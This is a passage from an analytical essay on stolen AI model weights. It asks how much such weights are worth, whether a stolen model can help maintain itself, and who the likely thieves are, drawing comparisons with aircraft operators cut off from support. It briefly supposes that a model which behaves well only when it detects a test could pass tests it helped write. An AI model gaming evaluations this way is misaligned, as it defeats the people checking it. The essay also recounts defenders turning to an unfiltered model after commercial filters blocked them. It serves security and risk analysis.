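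Writers on weight theft disagree about how this affects the value of a stolen model. Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would be worth much if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind, though he makes an exception for an unreleased model that could speed up the thief's own research. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival who stole weights could erase years of a country's technological lead. Nevo also thinks a thief might gain years, but is more worried about abuse. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer releases a better one.

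A model's short life matters more to the argument from precedent than its price does. Many of the problems in the older cases took years to develop, as stocks of parts ran out and experienced people left. A thief who replaces a model every year may never run into them.

### Could the model repair itself?

A capable model can help its operator find and fix faults, which no aircraft can do. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff first tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked them. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers. With AI's help, they finished in hours work that usually takes days.

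In this case the model without its maker's filters was more useful than the supported ones. But Hugging Face is an unusually strong operator, and it was using GLM-5.2 to study an attack, not to repair the model itself. A stolen model could write software for running itself, design tests or suggest examples for fine-tuning. METR thinks that help from AI explains most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, so models can evidently help with this kind of work when they are used by good researchers with plenty of computing power.

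A model is less reliable at finding its own faults. It may miss a mistake that comes from a gap in its training. If it has learned to behave well only when it detects a test, it may also pass tests it helped to write. The thief could reduce this danger by having a different model, such as an open-weight one, check the work.

### Would the thief be a weak operator?

Many of the operators in the historical cases were already struggling when they lost support. Iran had just purged its pilots, and the Afghan air force had never trained enough mechanics. Stealing a leading model's weights is difficult, so the thief would more likely be a strong operator. Banerjee argues that anyone able to take the weights has probably also taken many of the developer's research secrets, which would replace some of the engineering advice the developer would have given. Israel was in a similar position, with both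 the Mirage engine documents and engineers who could use them.

Running the largest models also takes skill and money, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) predicts that the danger from misuse of the most advanced open-weight models will come mainly from well-resourced groups. A state with its own AI laboratories would have people who had trained similar models and could learn the quirks of a stolen one, so doing without the maker's support might be only a nuisance.

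However, a thief who is good at breaking into computers may not be good at running AI, and may pass the weights on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the risks from a model spread irreversibly once its weights are public. A criminal group or small state that got the weights this way would have neither the developer's support nor the original thief's engineers, so it would be much more like the weak operators in the older cases.
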